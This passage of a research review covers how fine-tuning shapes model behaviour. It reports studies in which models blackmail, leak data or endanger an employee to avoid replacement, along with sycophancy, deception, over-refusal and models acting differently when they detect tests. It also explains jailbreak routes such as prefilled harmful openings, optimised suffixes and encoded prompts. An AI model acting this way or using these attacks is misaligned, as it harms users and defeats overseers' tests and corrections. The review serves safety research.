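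A developer could extend consistency training to praise by having the model review a stranger's poem, then training it to give the same review when the user claims to be the poet. This would remove any extra kindness towards the user. But if the model already praises strangers' bad poems, it would learn to praise the user's bad poems just as much. The developer would then need better reviews to train on, and would still have to find a way to judge the poems.

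### Do they make models contrarian?

A model that always disagreed with users would do well on many of these tests. In the consistency experiments, the user always suggested a wrong answer, in both training and testing. The training responses therefore agreed with the user only when the model itself had made the same mistake. A model could fit most of this data by learning never to pick the user's suggestion, and ordinary exam questions wouldn't reveal this because they contain no suggestions.

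Wei and colleagues trained models on examples where the user was right as well as examples where the user was wrong, which should discourage automatic disagreement. But they tested the models only on false sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise correct ones even when no user opinion was given.

There is some evidence that training on Wei and colleagues' data can overcorrect for sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues used a test in which the user disagrees with a friend. A positive score means the model tends to side with the user, and a negative score means it tends to side with the friend. After training on this data, the score fell from −0.28 to −1.82 for the 2B model and from 1.21 to −0.89 for the 9B model, so both favoured the friend. This is one small test, but the result is consistent with the models having learned to resist the user.

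Ignoring what users think can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model is 60% confident in the first of two answers, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions prefers the second. If their errors are independent, the probability that the first answer is correct becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

A model should change its answer when a user's opinion is good evidence that the answer is wrong. In Wei and colleagues' data, however, every user is a professor with a doctorate in the relevant field, and their opinions carry no information about the correct answer, so a model could learn from the data to disregard experts.

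Challenging a model's answers can also make it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues had a user respond to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After SFT, OLMo 3 7B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of questions, but its overall accuracy rose by 8.3 points after the challenge, so it must have corrected itself on about 24% of questions. Some of those corrections may have come from having a second attempt, but a model trained never to back down would have made none of them.

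A fair test has to include users who are right. Zhao and colleagues used a factual test that presents each question in four ways: with no opinion, with the user suggesting the right answer, with the user doubting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a wrong one. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the SFT model lost 7.6 points of accuracy when the user was wrong, compared with 4.4 for the model that was simply given a description of the group in the prompt. SFT still looked better when they averaged the changes in accuracy across all the opinions, because its average was closer to zero. That was only because its larger losses cancelled out more of what it gained from users who were right.

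## Where do the gains fail to carry over?

So far, researchers have tested most remedies on prompts that closely resemble the training data. The fine-tuned behaviour often weakens when the situation, the test or the form of the text changes, even though the model can still do the task. Some remedies have carried over well, including at least one that used only SFT.

### Agents trained on chat data

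Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models misbehaved in the honeypots mainly because their safety data consisted almost entirely of chats. Such data had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. The researchers also considered that the training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the misconduct, or that the misconduct might have been a side effect of training on other skills, such as coding.

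To test whether the models had reverted to behavior learned in pre-training, researchers changed the base model's training data and kept the later fine-tuning the same. They generated 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Anthropic's constitution. The stories weren't designed around blackmail or the other honeypots. A base model trained on the stories and then on a generic set of chats misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than one trained only on the chats. This fits the idea that the models had been acting out a character from their pre-training data.

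The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that RL reduced misalignment even in a baseline model with no special data, so the RL wasn't encouraging misalignment. But that RL used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result can't show whether training on coding or other skills contributed to the problem in Claude 4.

The difficult-advice dataset succeeded even though it contained only chats, so a lack of agentic examples can't be the whole problem. A developer who tried to fix that lack by adding plain agentic transcripts would have done much worse than one who added better chats.

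### Passing the test without passing the audit

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on imitations of a test can improve the score on that test without improving much else. Training on synthetic honeypots nearly eliminated misconduct in the real honeypots, but did not reduce misalignment in an automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on three million tokens of difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in that audit, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots.

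Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, the company trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in size and many other details of their training. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence because every version started from the same model.

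Training on imitations also makes the test less informative. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Trustworthy models pass the honeypot test 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is trustworthy rises to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

If training on imitations raises the pass rate of untrustworthy models to 90% but leaves them untrustworthy elsewhere, a pass raises the probability that a model is trustworthy only from 0.50 to 0.51. The score improves, but the developer loses a way to detect untrustworthy models.

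Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak. They object to it when the test is a proxy for a broader failure, as the honeypots are.

### The same request in unfamiliar text

A model's abilities can also carry over to a new form of text when its refusals don't. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, rewrote prompts using simple, reversible rules that kept the meaning but made the text look unlike ordinary language. They fine-tuned models to work with the rewritten text, then gave them exam questions and harmful requests in both forms:

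| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini, plain | GPT-4.1 mini, rewritten | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 62.7% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| Science questions | 89.0% | 90.0% | 57.3% | 72.3% |
| School mathematics | 83.0% | 88.0% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests | 13.3% | 74.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |

Both models answered most kinds of exam question about as well in either form, but complied with far more harmful requests in the rewritten form. The researchers report a similar gap between abilities and alignment outside safety.

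The fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the increase in unsafe responses. The training data for these results included harmful examples in the rewritten form, at a density of 0.1, so the models may have learned directly that harmful answers were acceptable in that form. The effect also appeared when the training data was entirely benign, though it often grew with the share of harmful examples.

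The comparison is cleaner for models that learned the rewriting rules from examples in the prompt, because their parameters did not change. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Their safety training was intact, but it applied less reliably to the unfamiliar text.

Each test used only 100 prompts, and the pattern had exceptions. Mistral 7B already gave unsafe answers to about 80% of the plain requests, so it had little room to get worse. Qwen 2.5 7B almost completely lost its ability to do math when the problems were rewritten. Few ordinary users write this way, and the researchers limit their conclusions mainly to this controlled setting. Still, the result shows that a model can understand a request well enough to answer it, yet not treat it as one it should refuse.

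### Safety that stops after the first few words

Even within a single response, safety training can affect less than it seems to. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama 2 7B Chat, when given 330 harmful instructions, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

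Those opening words sharply reduce harmful responses, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The base model had learned in pre-training that text in ordinary documents rarely goes on to comply after it begins with a refusal.

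Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. Let $h$ be a harmful response to a prompt $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\, p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose that before training, a model produces the first token of a harmful response with probability 0.5 and, given that token, completes the response with probability 0.9. The full response then has a probability of 0.45. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full response falls to 0.0009. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model will still complete the harmful response with probability 0.9.

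Ordinary SFT data does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful response. People don't normally write responses that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse, so the data has no examples of a model changing course. RL doesn't help much either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that the reward could penalise.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing recovery examples, 256 in all, each combining a harmful instruction, a harmful response and a refusal. Half of the time, the model saw the instruction followed by the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful response, and was trained to switch to the refusal. The other half of the time, the refusal directly followed the instruction. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on its own earlier responses to harmless instructions.

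The table shows how often different attacks produced harmful responses:

| Attack | Original Llama 2 7B Chat | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful response supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results for supplied openings are the least surprising, because the training examples had the same form. The gains against the other two attacks are better evidence that the effect carried over, although the optimised text still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. The remedy also gave more safety training to a model that already had some, so the comparison with the original model doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recovery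 examples rather than the additional training.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety alignment in current models as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can recognise harm well into a response, so a model may continue writing something it could identify as harmful. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, the model's internal activations at that point differed between harmful and harmless responses, and the difference was clearer in longer responses.

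### Why demonstrations leave the value open

One reason for these failures is that different values can produce the same demonstrations. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing either affordable things or American things.

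Before this fine-tuning, they trained two copies of the base model on synthetic documents about a model spec, a written statement of intended conduct much like a constitution. One copy's documents explained the cheese preferences as coming from valuing affordability, and the other's as coming from valuing America. Both copies then had the same SFT on the cheese data. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese data showed the values less strongly.

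The odds calculation for the candid adviser and the flatterer explains why more cheese data wouldn't settle the matter. If both values predict the demonstrations $D$ equally well, then

$$\frac{P(\text{affordability} \mid D)}{P(\text{America} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{affordability})}{P(\text{America})}$$

The demonstrations fit both values equally well, so the model's earlier expectations determine which one it learns. A developer can either collect demonstrations where the two values call for different responses or change the model's expectations beforehand, as the documents did.

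Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on agents. In their tests, a model runs a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn conversations without any such scenario. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
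|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The lessons clearly carried over from conversation to tool use. But the spec specifically addressed self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the motives these tests provoke. It explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models had therefore been trained on the moral theme of the test, even though its format was new to them, so the results don't show that the training would prevent an unrelated kind of misconduct.

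More SFT data can also narrow the gap. The researchers varied the amount from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained with the documents needed 10 to 60 times less SFT data to reach a similar result, though this comparison doesn't count the documents themselves. On Qwen 3, SFT with written reasoning caught up when given the most data. Both methods then brought misalignment close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

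Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both longer specs reduced misalignment, but explanations did more than subrules to stop models from twisting a safety policy to justify a harmful act. On Qwen 2.5, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

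This is better evidence for explaining rules than the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, where varying the justifications had little effect. The justifications here were more substantial and concerned the conduct being tested. But adding subrules also helped, so some of the benefit of the longer specs came from having more guidance of any kind.

### Teaching the constitution with documents

If a model's expectations matter this much, a developer needs an effective way to tell it what its character should be. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on documents about Claude's constitution with separate models trained on chats that conveyed the same information. To make each chat, they wrote a user question that one of the documents could answer and used a lightly reworded version of that document as the assistant's response.

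The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall about the constitution and made things up about it less often. This held for every style of document the researchers tried. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, where a model has to apply what it knows.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a base model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat data mainly teaches it how an assistant behaves. A model trained on chats about an unfamiliar constitution might learn that the constitution's contents are true, or that the assistant invents confident answers when asked about its values, because either lesson would produce the training responses.

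In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better in the blackmail test, though knowing the constitution doesn't guarantee following it. Training on a large set of documents that emphasized positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and many didn't involve dramatic dilemmas. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

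After all this training, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This gap persisted even when the SFT data included high-quality responses based on the constitution, and Opus 4.5 had it too. A model can apparently learn a good description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

### Remedies that carried over

The most extensive evidence of successful transfer comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and no text written by a stronger model. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for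 each fault, but not the test questions.

Chen and colleagues then tested the top method for each of the ten faults on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and each method beat the untrained model. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in almost all of the multi-turn audits. Anthropic reports that, on the benchmarks the agents could see, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

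SFT was the main training method in 56% of the 1,601 proposals, and preference training in 28%. The best method against deception in Gemma 2 2B closed 82% of the gap using ordinary SFT on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, with responses based on the model's own answers. Some of the training prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Like harmless prompts containing the word "kill", these pairs prevented the model from relying on a superficial cue, in this case the presence of a claim in the prompt.

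The method that worked best against deception improved the audit results, but much less than it improved the benchmark scores. On the audit's scale from 1 (best) to 10, the score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. A method with a middling benchmark score did about as well on the audit, at 5.4.

Sycophancy was at the bottom of the range, with 26% of the gap closed. To see what SFT contributed, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen 3.5 2B with restrictions on the methods that the agents could use:

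| Permitted methods | Overall | Feedback on work | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on public, templated or self-generated data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus KL self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction on the training method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Each figure is the share of the gap that the best method closed. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a benchmark with almost no improvement pulls it down sharply. SFT alone made the model's feedback on a piece of work much less sycophantic but hardly affected how it judged users' personal conflicts.

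KL self-distillation trains the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, for example one that sees the question without the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT can't express this objective with any data, which seems too strong, because SFT on enough samples from a teacher has the same goal as matching the teacher's probabilities, as the derivation for context distillation showed. But a sample provides only one token at each position, while the full probabilities also include how plausible the alternatives were. That extra information could matter a lot when training lasts only 30 minutes.

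The best unrestricted method also improved the teacher by shifting its internal activations away from sycophancy, so the successful transfer for sycophancy is not evidence about SFT alone. Chen and colleagues didn't run the unseen benchmark or the audits on the SFT-only versions. Each restricted search was also a single run on one small model.

A higher benchmark score didn't always lead to better transfer. When the researchers required the agents to propose more novel methods for reducing sycophancy, the best new method beat the original winner on the benchmarks. But in the audit, it did worse than the original winner and barely better than the untrained model.

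Gains also transferred poorly when agents worked on only one benchmark. Agents that tried to improve a single test of prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on one related test, and the model got worse on another (−11.9%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark achieved almost no average improvement on the others. Gains in the main experiments probably transferred better because those experiments used several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one.

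Some of the available gains would also have made the models less useful. In a separate search that targeted ten faults together in a 32-billion-parameter model, the version with the highest combined safety score reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many benign requests. The best version that passed their checks scored 21.6. The methods in the main experiments also lowered scores for following precise instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The checks could not reject drops of that size because the samples were too small.

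In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some supervised alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the model to an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve that score, so the result doesn't show how well the training would carry over to a different audit.

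### How much reassurance does an audit give?

Audits cover more situations than benchmarks, but not every situation a deployed model will face. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their honeypots, but acknowledge that their auditing can't rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning, but they may see little of the evidence behind it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers assessed the company's account of its models without testing the models themselves.

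Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since described a higher level of access for independent evaluators.

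## What else does a model pick up from the training responses?

A training response reflects both the conduct a developer wants to teach and the habits of the model that wrote it. A model trained on that response can pick up some of these habits even when no example openly displays them. This makes it hard to remove an unwanted trait by deleting bad examples, and replacing the responses in those examples works better.

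### Swapping the teacher

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). They examined three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT alone, a stage at which Gemini models already behave much like the released versions, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*:

- Blackmail: how often the model blackmails someone in a modified version of the honeypot test.
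- Date confusion: how often the model doubts that it is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Negative emotion: how intensely the model expresses distress, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits, and built four datasets from them. One kept the original responses, which came from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three had new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset.

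Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not with the original Olmo responses. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have made the difference. In the Kimi and GLM results too, the student's scores rose and fell with its teacher's. However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

The pattern was different for negative emotion, which fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's but changed little with the choice of teacher. Pre-training also seems to matter, because the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after training on Olmo data.

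A model might also avoid blackmail because it never notices the opportunity, which is probably why Olmo itself scored so low. This doesn't seem to explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash. The version trained on Olmo responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail.

### Replacing responses or deleting prompts

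Google DeepMind then looked for the examples responsible. A judge model picked out 540 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo response involved role-play, and 734 where either response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to the role-play prompts and Olmo's responses to everything else was enough to produce blackmail. Reversing the sources eliminated it. Making the same swaps with the date prompts had the same effect on date confusion.

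Deleting these prompts, however, had almost no effect. A model trained on the remaining Gemini responses still showed the trait.

The odds calculation for the candid adviser and the flatterer suggests why. Suppose the model starts with even odds between a blackmailer and a decent assistant. Each Gemini response to a role-play prompt is 1.02 times as likely to come from the blackmailer, and each of the other 9,460 Gemini responses is 1.001 times as likely. Olmo's responses favour the decent assistant by the same factors. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern:

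| Role-play responses | Other responses | Odds of the blackmailer | Blackmail in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 560 million to 1 | Present |
| Deleted | Gemini | 13,000 to 1 | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | 0.29 to 1 | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | 3.4 to 1 | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo | 1 to 13,000 | Absent |

Deleting the role-play examples removes the strongest evidence for the blackmailer but leaves thousands of weak hints, whereas replacing them adds evidence against it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it also predicts a sudden switch when about half the responses come from each source. When the researchers mixed the two sources at random, date confusion instead rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.

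Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the scenario as role-play, and that the student inherits this tendency. But role-play can't fully explain the blackmail, because almost every subset of prompts they tried affected it, including one of just 89 prompts on which either model had refused. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts alone, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. By contrast, only the date prompts affected date confusion more than expected from their number.

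### Does filtering ever work?

The difference between replacing and deleting also appears in open models. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that blackmails almost every time in one version of the test, to answer 20,000 Olmo prompts. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a chat-trained model from Nvidia:

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
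|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All Gemma responses | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted (844) | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.7% |

The effect depends on the student. Blackmail didn't transfer to two smaller base models, one of which often produced gibberish in the test.

Conmy found an even clearer case with Qwen 3.5 9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. After training on Qwen's answers, Llama 3.2 3B denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%, even though a filter had removed the only four responses out of 20,000 that were on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding 660 prompts about China reduced the rate to around 5% when the answers were honest ones from another model, but raised it to 48% when they came from Qwen.

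In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on more ordinary habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours, including refusing, using bold type and telling users their feelings are valid. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

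Except for refusal, this was usually no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Even stripping all the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers containing bold type. Many of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone, so SFT may have brought out an assistant-like character that the model had already learned.

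The same methods worked well when the harmful data formed a distinct group. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A judge model then selected 6,000 examples to remove, including 97% of the bad advice. Removing them reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

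Filtering is therefore a limited way to improve response quality. It can remove a batch of bad advice or change how often a model refuses, but it is much less reliable at removing habits that run through everything a teacher writes. This may partly explain why discarding transcripts that contained misbehavior helped so little in Anthropic's honeypot experiments. If a developer can identify the situations where a trait matters, it should keep the prompts for those situations and get better responses to them.

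### How do the traits get through?

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples. A judge screening for blackmail wouldn't flag a response for playing a character too readily, even if that habit later led to blackmail. Conmy tested stricter filtering for negative emotion, using responses from Gemma 3 27B. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 responses instead of 1,011, but the student's average distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, within the variation between runs. Almost all the newly removed responses were borderline cases. This suggests that stricter filtering of the same kind won't help, but the student could still be picking up the trait from habits the judge wasn't screening for. In the China experiment, for example, answers about politics in general could have carried some of the bias.

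A model may also acquire another model's traits from text unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Misalignment spread the same way, even through mathematical reasoning that the researchers had filtered for correct and harmless content.

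Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version shows why. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some prompt respond to changes in its parameters. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own change is approximately

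$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. This argument requires both models to have started from the same parameters, because otherwise $J$ and $\Delta_T$ describe different networks. Consistent with this, training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen 2.5.

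Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters, and Conmy's teachers and students came from different families, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain these results. But other kinds of hidden transfer are possible. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites work on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher's traits passed between model families even after the training data was filtered by meaning. Conmy suspects that those filters missed ordinary associations, such as the one between London and rain.

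Individual results in this area can also be very noisy. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an auditing model removed one of 1,200 agent transcripts. The students' average rate of destructive actions was 35.5% before the removal and 41.8% after it. In one of the three training runs, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, which is hard to attribute to anything but chance.

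A broader explanation is that the student infers a whole character from the responses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the model more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This is the reasoning behind the odds calculation.

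The experiments count against the simplest versions of this idea. If the student had learned a single "Gemini" character, all three of Gemini's traits should have depended on the teacher, but negative emotion didn't. The student also doesn't have to believe that it is its teacher. When Conmy removed all responses that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. The student could still have inferred an unnamed character, but that explanation is harder to test because almost any combination of traits could belong to some character.

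Finally, the training prompts may not cover some situations. If no prompt shows how to behave when a user keeps saying the model is wrong, the model has to rely on what it learned in pre-training. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's result for negative emotion, but that result could also have arisen because some of Gemini's original prompts elicited frustrated responses. Missing prompts can't explain why students that saw identical prompts differed in blackmail and date confusion, but they may help explain why deletion fails, because removing every role-play prompt leaves the model with no direct guidance on role-play.

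### When narrow bad data spreads

The responses above looked harmless but still passed on traits. Visibly bad responses can also teach a model much more than the fault they contain. Marks and colleagues describe the best-known example, emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world in unrelated conversations.

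*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The persona explanation accounts for the difference, because a programmer who secretly inserts a vulnerability is probably careless or malicious, while one who does so for a class is only following instructions. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting, by explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the response is weaker evidence about the assistant's character.

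Measurements of models' internal features also support this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on incorrect answers in many domains strengthened features associated with bad characters, and that one "toxic persona" feature had a particularly strong effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened individual features of this kind in otherwise well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

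*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* blocked the part of the model's internal activity that represented personas learned before fine-tuning. With this part blocked during fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. The paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the misalignment worse. Prompt diversity can therefore help bad behavior generalize too, because examples from several domains make it harder for the model to treat the fault as specific to one.

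A developer who wants a model with good values therefore needs to check even data that has no obvious connection to values. A coding dataset full of concealed vulnerabilities could do more harm than a small set of poor answers about ethics. Emergent misalignment should be easier to prevent than Gemini's date confusion, because the faults are visible in the data and a good judge can remove them. Mistakes can also be corrected later. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of further training on benign data reversed the misalignment, even when that data had nothing to do with alignment.

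### Side effects of sycophantic data

Flattery doesn't seem to spread in the same way. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sycophantic answers written by GPT-5 mini. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points on tests of harmful compliance, deception and general values. This result also fits the persona explanation, because a character who flatters people doesn't necessarily want to harm them.

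As a side effect, the training did make most of the models better at telling when researchers were testing them. To measure this, Baek and colleagues had trained the models on documents that associated evaluations with a harmless coding habit, adding type hints to Python code. They then gave the models programming tasks written in a style resembling either AI researchers' technical prose or ordinary users' writing. A model that used type hints mainly for the researchers' style scored higher on what the paper calls evaluation awareness. The term refers only to this sensitivity to cues.

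The increase was statistically significant for GPT-OSS-120B (p = 0.016), Qwen 30B (p = 0.012) and Qwen 235B (p = 0.037), but not for GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.089). This evidence is fairly weak, since only the Qwen 30B result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four models (threshold 0.0125). Also, GPT-5 mini wrote the sycophantic answers, so the students might have picked up the sensitivity from its other habits.

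If the effect is real, it makes sycophancy a problem for safety testing as well as for users. Baek and colleagues suggest that a model might misbehave in a test because it has learned to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. A sycophantic model could also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested for good conduct. In either case, the test would be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

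### Can developers predict the shift before training?

A developer would ideally know which examples will make a model more sycophantic before paying to train it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain and test the method. For a prompt $x$ with training response $y$, the score is

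$$s(x, y) = v^\top \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt, and $a$ gives the activations for each response. The score is high if the training response is more sycophantic, by this measure, than the model's own response.

Suppose a gushing training reply about a poem measures 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply measures 2.8. The example's score is the difference, 0.2. A milder training reply about a business plan measures 2.0 and the model's own reply measures 0.5, so that example scores 1.5 and should shift the model more.

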